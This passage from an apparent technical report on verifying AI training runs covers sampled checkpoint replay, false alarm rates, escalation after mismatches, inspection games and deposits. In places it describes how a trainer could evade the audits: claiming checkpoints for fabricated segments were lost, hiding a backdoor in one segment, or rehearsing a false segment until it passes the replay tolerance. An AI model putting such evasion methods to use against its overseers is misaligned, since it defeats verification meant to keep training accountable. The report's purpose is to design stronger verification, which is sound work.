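Short segments are therefore most useful when replay is inefficient. With 2,000 segments, an inspector using a simulation that runs ten times slower would do better to get the type of chip the trainer used and repeat the entire run.

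The inspector also needs a cluster large enough to hold the model. A training state of 10 TB fills at least 125 chips with 80 GB of memory each, leaving no room for the calculations. A larger cluster finishes sooner. If the trainer used 10,000 chips for 60 days and the inspector has 1,000 of the same type, replaying 277 of the 2,000 segments takes 83 days. If the same run is divided into 20,000 segments, replaying 296 of them takes about nine days.

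### Comparing the total with a 10% ceiling

Cankaya, whose design comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI risk research organisation, expects governments and companies to accept verification only if it costs less than 10%, and ideally less than 1%, of the price of the hardware it monitors. This limit is a judgement about politics and business. It covers the whole verification system, including network monitoring and physical security, so replay can use only part of the budget. If a data centre is always busy with runs that face the same audit, the replay share roughly equals the extra hardware the inspectors need, as a share of the data centre's own hardware.

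The next table compares the arrangements for the example run at f = 1% and P = 95%. It leaves out hashing, calibration and any slowdown from deterministic software.

| Arrangement | Extra compute, one replay | Extra compute, three replays | Peak storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 segments, all checkpoints kept | 13.9% | 42% | 20 PB |
| 20,000 segments, all checkpoints kept | 1.5% | 4.4% | 200 PB |
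| 20,000 segments, undrawn checkpoints deleted after every 100 | 1.5% | 4.4% | 7 PB |
| 20,000 segments, every tenth checkpoint kept | 8.1% | 11.1% | 20 PB |

Deleting checkpoints in stages is the best of these options if the inspector can follow the run from the start. Even with three replays, it uses less than half of the 10% budget. Choi and colleagues' checks on every segment would add another 1.3%. An inspector who arrives after the run has ended can use only what the trainer kept. For that case, the cheapest remaining option is to require 200 PB of storage before the run begins.

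Liu and Sharma's system needs no stored checkpoints, but its 19% increase in training time is well above the ceiling.

Reaching the ideal of 1% of the run's compute is much harder. With three replays of each segment, the trainer would have to divide the example run into about 90,000 segments, or one for roughly every two steps. Alternatively, the inspector could aim to catch f = 10% instead of 1%. That requires only 29 of the 20,000 segments, and replaying each of them three times takes 0.44% of the run's compute.

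## What a clean sample shows and what to do after a mismatch

Suppose the inspector replays 277 of the example run's 2,000 segments and all of them match. This result limits how much of the run the trainer could have fabricated, but it doesn't give the probability that the trainer was honest. A mismatch is also hard to interpret, because numerical differences and hardware faults can cause a mismatch even in a segment that the trainer computed honestly.

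### The limit that a clean sample sets

If n replays produce no mismatch, the upper limit on f at 95% confidence is about

3 / n

This is the earlier approximation n ≈ 3/f, solved for f. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the same rule to surgeons who have treated more than 30 patients without seeing a certain complication. For 277 replays, the rule gives an upper limit of 1.1%. The exact formula gives a slightly lower limit of 19 fabricated segments, or 0.95%. If the trainer had fabricated 20 or more, at least 95% of possible samples would have included at least one of them.

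The limit covers only fabrication that a replay can recognise. If replays recognise only half of the fabricated segments they check, the limit doubles to about 2.2%. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, a standard from the US regulator of company auditors, warns that an auditor can examine every item and still fail to recognise a misstatement. It adds that sampling recorded items cannot reveal items left out of the books. Likewise, a clean sample reveals nothing about training that the trainer never logged.

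A bug in the inspector's software could also produce a clean sample. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) describes a similar bug in a system that repairs errors in GPU arithmetic. The repair routine had been failing without warning, so the measured repair times were those of failed repairs. The test program now stops unless a trial repair succeeds first. An inspector can take a similar precaution by replaying one segment known to be honest and one known to be false before each audit.

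### From a limit to a probability

To estimate the probability of fraud, the inspector also needs a prior, the probability assigned to fraud before the audit. Suppose the prior is 10% that the trainer fabricated at least 1% of the run, and 90% that it was honest. An audit with P = 95% misses such a fraud at most 5% of the time. If honest trainers always pass, Bayes' rule gives

(0.10 × 0.05) / (0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 1) = 0.55%

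The probability of fraud therefore falls from 10% to at most about 0.55%. The table shows the result for other priors and for a trainer suspected of fabricating a single segment. In that case, 277 replays would find the fabricated segment 13.85% of the time.

| Probability of fraud before the audit | After a clean audit, if the suspected fraud covers 20 segments | After a clean audit, if it covers one segment |
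|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05% | 0.9% |
| 10% | 0.55% | 8.7% |
| 50% | 4.8% | 46% |
| 90% | 31% | 89% |

A clean audit is therefore strong evidence against large-scale fabrication, but very weak evidence against a backdoor that fits into one segment.

No prior is neutral enough for everyone to accept. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) considers a new medical agent that caused no serious reaction in 167 patients. The 3/n rule puts the risk at no more than 1.8%. Priors that statisticians commonly treat as uninformative gave upper limits from almost zero to 1.8%. A prior based on an older agent's known risk of 0.15% gave a limit of 0.11%. An inspector should therefore report the number of replays and the limit on f, and let each reader apply a prior.

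The IAEA also separates inspection results from its overall judgement. It says that absolute assurance is impossible, and it evaluates all the relevant information it has before concluding that all of a state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use.

### False alarms over a whole audit

An honest trainer passes only if every sampled segment passes. Su and colleagues calculate the risk of a false alarm with the exact sampling formula, where R is the number of honest segments that would fail a replay:

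1 − C(N − R, n) / C(N, n)

If each honest replay instead has its own chance r of failing, the formula becomes

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

The next table applies this to 277 replays. The last column gives the probability of fraud after at least one mismatch, again assuming a 10% prior that the trainer fabricated 20 segments.

| False rejection rate per segment | Honest audits with a false alarm | Probability of fraud after a mismatch |
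|---|---|---|
| 0.0018% | 0.5% | 95% |
| 0.055% (average in Su and colleagues' transfer tests) | 14% | 43% |
| 0.1% | 24% | 31% |
| 1.1% (worst case in those tests) | 95% | 10% |

In the last row, a mismatch tells the inspector almost nothing, because nearly every honest audit produces one.

Su and colleagues calculate deposits by assuming that an honest trainer fails 0.5% of audits, a figure they call conservative. Achieving that figure with 277 replays would require the rate in the first row. Even with the 25 replays in their recommended design, their average transfer rate would produce false alarms in 1.4% of audits.

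Showing that r is low enough takes a lot of compute. To keep false alarms below 5% of audits, r must be below about 0.0185%. By the 3/n rule, the inspector would need about 16,200 honest replays with no rejections to be 95% confident of that, which would take eight times the compute of the example run. Nuclear inspectors have a similar difficulty. *The impact of metrology study sample size on uncertainty in IAEA safeguards* (Burr, 2016) shows that the inspectors' estimates of the false alarm rate depend on how many measurements they made in earlier inspections.

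An inspector who treats the upper limit on the false rejection rate r as the true rate will also underestimate the probability of fraud after a mismatch. Winkler and colleagues describe the same effect in a newborn screening programme, where one baby was the first to test positive after about 13,000 correct negatives. Taking the upper limit as the test's false-positive rate gave a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder, while a full Bayesian calculation gave 5.3%.

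### Three ways to reduce false alarms

A wider tolerance makes fewer honest segments fail but lowers sensitivity. If it fell from 100% to 50%, the number of replays would rise from 277 to 557.

The inspector can instead repeat each failed replay on a second machine and count only the segments that fail twice. If the two failures are independent, a false rejection rate of 0.1% falls to one in a million, and false alarms fall from 24% of audits to 0.03%. Even a rate of 1.1% would produce false alarms in only 3.3% of audits. At the 0.1% rate, an audit of an honest run needs less than one repeat on average, so this adds almost no computation. It does make the audit slightly less likely to catch a fabricated segment that has some chance of passing each replay.

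The failures may not be independent, though. In some of Su and colleagues' tests, the same honest run had one rejected segment under every boundary they tried, which suggests that some segments are unusually hard to reproduce. Repeating a replay on the same machine is even less reliable, because a defective processor can make the same error again. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021) describes a processor that miscalculated powers of specific numbers, and engineers could reproduce the error with 60 lines of code. The second replay should therefore use a different machine, preferably with the trainer's type of chip.

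The third option is to accept one mismatch per audit. For f = 1% and P = 95%, the chance of finding at most one fabricated segment must then be no more than 5%:

(1 − f)ⁿ + n f (1 − f)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05

Allowing one mismatch raises n from 299 to 473 by the basic formula, and from 277 to 431 in the example run. At a false rejection rate of 0.1%, false alarms fall from 24% to 7% of audits, but at 1.1% they stay at 95%. The inspector would also have to excuse a trainer caught with a single false segment, even if that segment joined two different runs.

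Company auditors leave some room for judgement when interpreting a sample. In an example from *AS 2315*, finding no deviations in 60 items can support the conclusion that no more than 5% of all items deviate, while finding two or more can rule out that conclusion. The example does not cover finding exactly one.

Repeating the replay is the best of these remedies for random errors because it takes little compute and doesn't automatically excuse a mismatch. If honest segments keep failing on different machines, the inspector probably calibrated the tolerance on the wrong data or hardware and should recalibrate it.

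### Missing and refused records

If the inspector drops a segment from the sample whenever the trainer fails to produce its checkpoint, the trainer can evade detection by claiming to have lost the checkpoints for fabricated segments. If 20 segments were fabricated, a sample of 277 would include 2.8 of them on average. The trainer could report those checkpoints as lost, and every remaining segment would match. Excusing even one missing checkpoint per audit would reduce the detection probability from 95% to 79%.

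A missing or refused record must therefore count as a mismatch. The PCAOB tells auditors testing a company's internal controls to ordinarily treat items they cannot check as deviations. The IAEA lists obstructing inspectors' access among the ways a state might conceal a diversion. Under Cankaya's proposal, a trainer fails the challenge outright if a requested record is missing or doesn't match its hash.

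This rule makes the trainer responsible for keeping backups. Checking 277 segments can require 554 checkpoints. If a trainer loses one checkpoint in 1,000 at random and has no copies, it will fail about 43% of audits. If it keeps a second copy of each checkpoint and the copies are lost independently, the figure drops to 0.06%.

The *AS 2315* rules for account balances let auditors consider alternative procedures when documents are missing, and a training audit could do the same. If checkpoint 730 is lost, the inspector could replay the 200 steps from checkpoint 729 to checkpoint 731, using a tolerance calibrated for that length. The missing checkpoint would count as a mismatch until this replay succeeded.

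Some segments may contain data that the trainer cannot show to anyone. The parties have to agree before the draw which segments are exempt for this reason, and exclude them from the audit's conclusion. If 100 of the 2,000 segments are exempt, the trainer could use them to hide a fraud covering 5% of the run.

### Escalating after a mismatch

One mismatch among 277 replays is compatible with a single fault, but also with as many as 32 fabricated segments at 95% confidence. The inspector can distinguish these possibilities in stages, so that an honest trainer does not face a full investigation over a rounding difference:

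1. **Repeat the replay.** Rerun the two control segments, then replay the failed segment on a second machine. If it now matches, record the event and clear the segment.
2. **Replay the neighbours.** Check five segments on each side, which takes 0.5% of the run's compute. A trainer who skipped part of the run probably skipped several segments in a row.
3. **Draw a fresh sample.** Use new public randomness to choose another 277 of the 1,723 segments outside the first sample. The neighbours can't replace this sample, because the inspector chose them for their position.
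4. **Investigate.** Ask the trainer to explain the mismatch and provide evidence. A second confirmed mismatch in either random sample should trigger this step immediately.

A clean second sample limits how extensive any fraud is likely to be, but it does not show what happened in the failed segment. If the inspector excused a single mismatch whenever the second sample was clean, the chance of catching 20 fabricated segments would be 94.4%, compared with 95% if no mismatch were excused. At a false rejection rate of 0.1%, without repeats on a second machine, 8% of honest trainers would have a second mismatch. An audit of an honest trainer would need about 335 random replays on average, fewer than the 431 needed to allow one mismatch from the start.

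The second and third steps are possible only if the trainer still has the undrawn checkpoints.

Escalation also gives a hostile inspector a reason to invent mismatches, since each one opens more of the trainer's records to inspection. In Cankaya's design, the clusters that repeat the computation must agree before any result leaves the secure site, and a disagreement triggers an investigation. But a deliberate fault can still leak one bit, so Cankaya suggests that the parties agree in advance on how many faults to tolerate.

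### Fault or fraud

Cankaya calls the remaining difficulty the attribution problem. When a hash fails to match, inspectors can't tell from the mismatch alone whether the trainer cheated, a cosmic ray flipped a bit, or the checking software made an error. Readily accepting technical excuses weakens deterrence, because a cheat can plan to use one. But if inspectors treat every error as a deliberate violation, false accusations will soon destroy the agreement. Cankaya cites the mistaken assessment that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating on ambiguous evidence.

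A strict rule can be fair for stored records. If a disk error damages a checkpoint, the trainer can submit a backup, and the inspector can safely allow several attempts because only the original file will match the hash. Errors in calculating the hash should be very rare. *DROIDCCT* (2026), which tested cryptography on Android devices, found roughly one failure in 10 billion operations for one type of digital signature, after excluding software bugs.

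A fault during the original training is much harder to resolve. The trainer may have saved and hashed a wrong result without noticing, so the record matches its hash but every correct replay differs from it. Simple checks for impossible values would miss most such faults. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026), only about 1% of 600 million values corrupted by GPU faults were infinite or not valid numbers. The neighbouring segments will replay correctly, since the trainer continued honestly from the damaged checkpoint, but a trainer who tampered with one segment would leave the same pattern.

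The machine may provide better evidence. *DROIDCCT* found one device that produced 13 invalid key exchanges, probably because of faulty hardware. A trainer who blames a defective chip should therefore be able to hand it over for testing, and other segments computed on that chip may also fail. To use this evidence, the inspector needs a record of which machines computed each segment, and the trainer must commit to it before the draw. The machine's error logs may not help, because the defective processor in *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* left no sign of the problem in its logs.

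If a particle strike caused the error, there may be nothing left to test. Cankaya wants the parties to test the system beforehand to learn its typical false alarms, and to agree on a procedure that always ends by attributing a mismatch to error or malice. The draft does not define that procedure, and some mismatches may remain unexplained even after careful investigation.

The parties could handle those cases by counting unexplained mismatches across all of a trainer's audits. If an honest trainer has an unexplained mismatch in 1% of audits, the chance of mismatches in three or more of ten audits is about 0.01%. A trainer who cheats once could still escape this way, so the parties should not excuse a mismatch that other evidence makes suspicious, such as an abrupt jump in the weights.

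## Deterring violations that sampling will probably miss

A sample of 277 segments from the example run has a 13.85% chance of including any particular segment, so the audit will probably miss a single fabricated one. The audit can still deter the trainer if the penalty is large enough compared with the gain from fabricating.

### How large the penalty must be

Let g be the trainer's gain from a successful fabrication, L the penalty if the inspector detects it, and P the detection probability. Suppose that detection also cancels the gain, for example because the customer rejects the model. The trainer then gains g with probability 1 − P and loses L with probability P. Cheating loses money on average if

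L > g (1 − P) / P

With 277 replays, deterring the fabrication of a single segment takes a penalty L of more than 6.2 times the gain. If 20 segments are fabricated, the detection probability P is about 95%, and a penalty of about a twentieth of the gain is enough.

Sometimes a violator keeps the gain after being caught, as when a state that secretly trained a model still has the weights after inspectors find out. The trainer then gets g whether or not it is caught, so the condition becomes L > g/P. The table shows both cases for a single fabricated segment in the example run.

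| Replays | Detection probability | Least penalty if detection cancels the gain | Least penalty if the trainer keeps the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 1.45% | 68 g | 69 g |
| 100 | 5% | 19 g | 20 g |
| 277 | 13.85% | 6.2 g | 7.2 g |
| 1,000 | 50% | 1 g | 2 g |
| 1,900 | 95% | 0.05 g | 1.05 g |

### Trainers who cheat only if they can hide it

This calculation assumes a trainer who weighs the risk of detection against the gain from cheating. Cryptographers call such a party a covert adversary. Aumann and Lindell (2009) introduced the idea in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, for computations in which parties who distrust each other combine their private data. Earlier protocols were mostly designed either for parties who follow the rules but may study the messages they receive, or for parties who will cheat whatever the consequences. Protecting against the second kind took far more computation.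 A covert adversary falls between the two, and Aumann and Lindell think many companies and governments fit this description because they would cheat only if they expected to avoid the embarrassment of being caught.

Their protocols have a deterrence factor ε, the minimum probability that the honest parties detect successful cheating. It applies only when cheating takes place. No protocol could guarantee it otherwise, because an adversary who cheats 1% of the time can be detected at most 1% of the time. For a single fabricated segment in the example run, ε is 13.85%.

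Aumann and Lindell's two-party protocol can reach much higher values of ε. One side prepares several encrypted copies of a computation, and the other opens all but one, chosen at random. Ten copies give an ε of about 90%, but replaying nine tenths of a training run would be impractical for an inspector.

Aumann and Lindell also require that a protocol practically never accuse an honest party, since a cheater who is caught could otherwise blame a malfunction. Bit-exact replay nearly meets this standard, except when hardware faults occur, but replay with a tolerance may fall well short.

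### A game between inspector and trainer

The deterrence condition assumes that the inspector audits every run. Audits are expensive, so an inspector who trusts the trainer will want to skip some, and a trainer who expects that will be tempted to cheat. Game theorists call this an inspection game. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) traces the field to work on arms control in the 1960s.

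Suppose the example run costs $1 billion, so 277 replays cost $138.5 million. Fabricating one segment would earn the trainer $10 million, and the penalty for getting caught is $200 million. An undetected fabrication does $5 billion of harm to the public, which the inspector represents, while a detected one does none. The table gives the average payoffs in millions of dollars, with the inspector's first.

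| | Trainer is honest | Trainer fabricates one segment |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector audits | −138.5, 0 | −4,446, −19.1 |
| Inspector does not audit | 0, 0 | −5,000, +10 |

Whatever the two sides choose, one of them would do better to switch. If the trainer is honest, the inspector saves money by not auditing. If the inspector doesn't audit, the trainer gains by fabricating. Fabrication makes an audit worthwhile, and an audit makes honesty the better choice again. The only equilibrium is therefore mixed, with each side choosing at random, using probabilities that leave the other indifferent between its two options.

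Let a be the probability of an audit. The trainer is indifferent when −19.1a + 10(1 − a) = 0, which gives a = 34%. In general,

a = g / (P(g + L))

Now let b be the probability that the trainer fabricates a segment, c the price of an audit, and h the harm. An audit prevents harm of bPh on average, so the inspector is indifferent when

b = c / (Ph)

which is 20% here.

The penalty doesn't appear in the formula for b. If it doubles to $400 million, the trainer still cheats 20% of the time, because the inspector cuts the audit rate from 34% to 18%. If the penalty is less than 6.2 times the gain, the formula for a gives more than 100%, so even auditing every run wouldn't deter the trainer.

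Shorter segments make the audit cheaper. Suppose the fabrication covers 100 steps and the run has 20,000 segments of ten steps each. The false steps then fill ten segments, and replaying 296 segments gives the same 14% chance of finding at least one of them. These replays cost about $15 million, which lowers b to about 2%.

### Announcing the audit rate

The inspector can do much better by making a binding promise. In the equilibrium above, the inspector's side loses an average of $1 billion per run. If the inspector instead commits to auditing 35% of runs, chosen by lottery, the trainer would lose about $0.2 million on average by fabricating, so it stays honest. The inspector's average cost falls to about $48 million per run.

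*A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non-constant-sum game* (Maschler, 1966) bases a solution on this advantage. The inspector can announce the probabilities in advance, but the other side has promised to comply and can't openly threaten to break its word. Avenhaus and colleagues call the inspector's position "leadership".

The inspector's promise to audit has to be credible, because once the trainer is honest, every audit looks like a waste of money. A public random draw can decide which runs to audit, just as it decides which segments to replay, so that the inspector can't quietly skip the chosen audits. The inspector announces only the audit rate in advance, and the trainer must not learn the result of the draw before committing to the log.

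### Spreading audits over several runs

*A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962), which appeared four years before Maschler's work, considers an inspector with a fixed number of inspections to spread over a longer series of events, such as tremors that might be secret nuclear tests. Ferguson and Melolidakis describe the rules in *On the Inspection Game*. At each stage, the inspector decides whether to use one of the remaining inspections. The other side sees every inspection and can violate the agreement once.

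Suppose a trainer will carry out two runs, and the inspector can afford one audit that is certain to expose any fabrication. The trainer gains 1 by cheating undetected, loses 1 if the audit exposes it, and gets 0 by staying honest. The inspector's payoffs are the reverse. Let p be the probability of auditing the first run. The trainer has two options in that run:

- **Stay honest.** If the inspector uses the audit now, the trainer can cheat safely in the second run. If not, the inspector will audit the second run, so the trainer stays honest there too. The average gain is p.
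- **Cheat.** The trainer loses 1 with probability p and gains 1 otherwise. The average gain is 1 − 2p.

The inspector does best by setting p = ⅓, which makes the two equal. The trainer still gains ⅓ on average, because it can see when the inspector has run out of audits. For ten runs and three audits, the formula in *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) gives a 26% probability of auditing the first run.

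An inspector who can vary the number of audits avoids this weakness. If each of the two runs has an independent 50% chance of an audit, the average is still one audit, but cheating in either run gains the trainer nothing on average. The inspector needs enough money for two audits in case both runs come up for audit.

Von Stengel also allows several violations with different rewards, such as repeated thefts of nuclear material that eventually yield enough for a bomb. The inspector wouldn't know how many earlier violations succeeded, but the best inspection probabilities don't depend on that number. This result assumes that the first detection ends the game. Ferguson and Melolidakis solve a version in which an offender who gets caught can carry on, using the example of a company that dumps toxic waste. With one inspection for 20 days and a fine twice the price of legal disposal, the inspector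 should inspect on the first day with probability 1/2. In Dresher's game with comparable payoffs, that probability is 1/21. Dresher's rule suits an audit better if a trainer who gets caught faces much tighter surveillance afterwards.

Committing to the schedule helps the inspector here too. Von Stengel finds that the other side then obeys the rules as long as any inspections remain. In the example with two runs, the trainer would cheat only in the second run, and only if the inspector had already audited the first.

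### Deposits for outsourced training

Su and colleagues turn the deterrence condition into a deposit that the provider pays in advance. Let R be the provider's fee, S the compute cost it saves by cheating, V any other benefit it gets if the cheating succeeds, and η the chance that an audit wrongly rejects honest work. A cheat who gets caught loses both the fee and the penalty L, so honesty pays better if

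(P − η)(R + L) > S + (1 − P)V

In their model of a million-step fine-tuning run with 2,000-step segments, the required deposit is about $2,436 at an audit rate of 1%, $493 at 5% and $256 at 10%.

Su and colleagues don't state the detection probability, P, behind these figures. Every deposit they list equals the cost of the audit committee plus $24.34 divided by the audit rate, so they have set P equal to the audit rate. This is correct if the provider fabricates exactly one segment. At the 5% rate, for example, the committee replays 25 of 500 segments and has a 5% chance of picking the false one. Ten false segments would raise P to about 40%, and a deposit of about $66 would be enough.

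The published deposits seem to leave out the false rejection rate, η, but they are about right if P includes both the chance of catching a violation and the chance of falsely rejecting one of the cheating provider's honest segments. With a 1% chance of being caught and the 0.5% η that Su and colleagues assume, a cheating provider's total chance of rejection is about 1.5%, one percentage point above an honest provider's. If P were only the 1% chance of being caught, P − η would be 0.5%, and the first deposit would double to about $4,870.

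The deposits are more than enough to deter a provider that only wants to save money. Su and colleagues' timings imply that renting a GPU for the whole run costs about $23, close to the $24.34 in the formula, so a provider that skips one of 500 segments saves about five cents. But the deposits offer little protection against a provider with another motive. If a backdoor in the customer's model were worth $10,000 to the provider, the deposits would have to be far larger, ignoring the fee, which also acts as a penalty.

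| Audit rate | Published deposit | Deposit if a backdoor is worth $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $2,436 | about $992,000 |
| 5% | $493 | about $190,000 |
| 10% | $256 | about $90,000 |

Few providers would deposit $190,000 for a job that costs $23 to run. The customer also has to guess how much a backdoor is worth to someone else.

### Gains larger than any penalty

A company can't lose more than it owns. If W is the largest penalty that anyone can enforce, deterrence requires

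P > g / (g + W)

With P at 13.85%, a company worth $10 billion can be deterred from a violation only if it would gain less than about $1.6 billion. If the gain equals the company's entire worth, P must exceed 50%, which requires replaying more than half the run when the violation is confined to one segment. Criminal penalties for executives can raise W, and Shavit notes that domestic regulators can use both civil and criminal penalties.

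States are harder to deter because they won't post a deposit that a rival could seize. The main penalty is the loss of an agreement that benefits them. Shavit gives the example of Russia, which allowed random US inspections of its missiles under the START treaties in exchange for certainty that the United States was keeping to the same limits. By the same arithmetic, an AI agreement would have to be worth more than 6.2 times what a state could gain from one fabricated segment, or 7.2 times if the state kept the gain even when caught. An agreement may be worth that much compared with a small advantage, but not compared with a model that a government expects to determine the outcome of a war. Sampling can't deter that violation unless it covers nearly the whole run.

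The other parties must also be willing to respond. If they leave half of all genuine detections unpunished, either by excusing them as technical faults or by ignoring them to save the agreement, P is effectively halved and the required penalty rises from 6.2 to 13.4 times the gain.

A detection is harder to ignore when outsiders can check the evidence. *Calling Out Cheaters* extends covert security so that whoever detects cheating also receives a certificate that convinces third parties and that nobody can forge to frame an innocent party. The paper argues that even a small deterrence factor is then enough, because public humiliation and legal consequences are much worse than private discovery. A committed training log provides similar evidence, since anyone with suitable hardware can repeat a failed replay. But a replay requires the trainer's weights and training data, whereas the paper's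 certificate reveals nothing about the honest party's data.

### False accusations and idle inspectors

False alarms hardly change the penalty needed to deter cheating if honest and dishonest trainers are equally likely to face them, but they make honesty more expensive. At a 1% audit rate, an honest provider in Su and colleagues' scheme has a 0.5% chance of losing a $2,436 deposit, an average loss of $12, or about half the cost of the run. At a 10% audit rate, the average loss is $1.28. A low audit rate with a large deposit therefore saves compute partly at the expense of honest providers, who may refuse the job. In *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, Avenhaus and Okada (1992) study inspections over time with false alarms and find that, under reasonable assumptions, the inspected party still complies if the inspector announces the procedure in advance.

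The people who carry out the replays need an incentive too. When nearly all trainers are honest, a committee member who approves every segment without replaying it will almost always be right and will save compute. Su and colleagues set the committee's fee high enough to cover its costs, but they assume that most members do the work. The organiser could test members by mixing in mock audits that contain known false segments. A member who approved one would forfeit a deposit. This is another inspection game, with the committee members as the ones being inspected. The organiser can make these false segments as frequent as it likes, whereas it can't control how often real fraud occurs.

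### Repeated audits and other ways to detect cheating

A trainer that fabricates one segment in each of ten example runs has a 77% chance of getting caught at least once, and after 21 runs the chance passes 95%. But on average, it goes undetected in 6.2 runs before it is first caught. If it keeps the gains from those runs, the penalty must still exceed 6.2 times the gain from one run to deter it.

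A smaller formal penalty is enough if the trainer has future contracts to lose. A trainer that expects ten more, each with a profit of at least 0.62 g, can be deterred without a deposit. This incentive weakens as the last contract approaches, so the customer might ask for a deposit towards the end. Customers can also reopen old logs after a detection and reclaim earlier gains. If they recovered the gains from all ten runs, a penalty of 2.9 g would deter a trainer who planned to cheat in every run, but deterring one who cheats only once would still take 6.2 g.

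Combining replay with other kinds of detection raises P for a single violation. Cankaya argues that covert adversaries are much easier to defend against than open attackers because they have to escape every layer of detection on every attempt. Suppose that replay has a 13.85% chance of exposing a fabricated segment, network monitoring 30%, and reports from staff 20%, where the last two figures are only illustrative. If the three are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

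1 − 0.8615 × 0.70 × 0.80 = 52%

and the required penalty falls from 6.2 to 0.93 times the gain. Each method has to be capable of detecting the violation in question. Network monitoring might reveal a hidden training run but would probably miss a few poisoned steps inside a declared one.

Cankaya also warns that an attacker can rehearse in secret on a copy of the inspection system and use only the methods that work reliably. The trainer can replay its own false segment on many kinds of chip and adjust it until it always stays within the tolerance. P is then zero for replay, and no penalty is large enough to make up for that, even though rehearsal can't reveal which segments a properly random draw will select.
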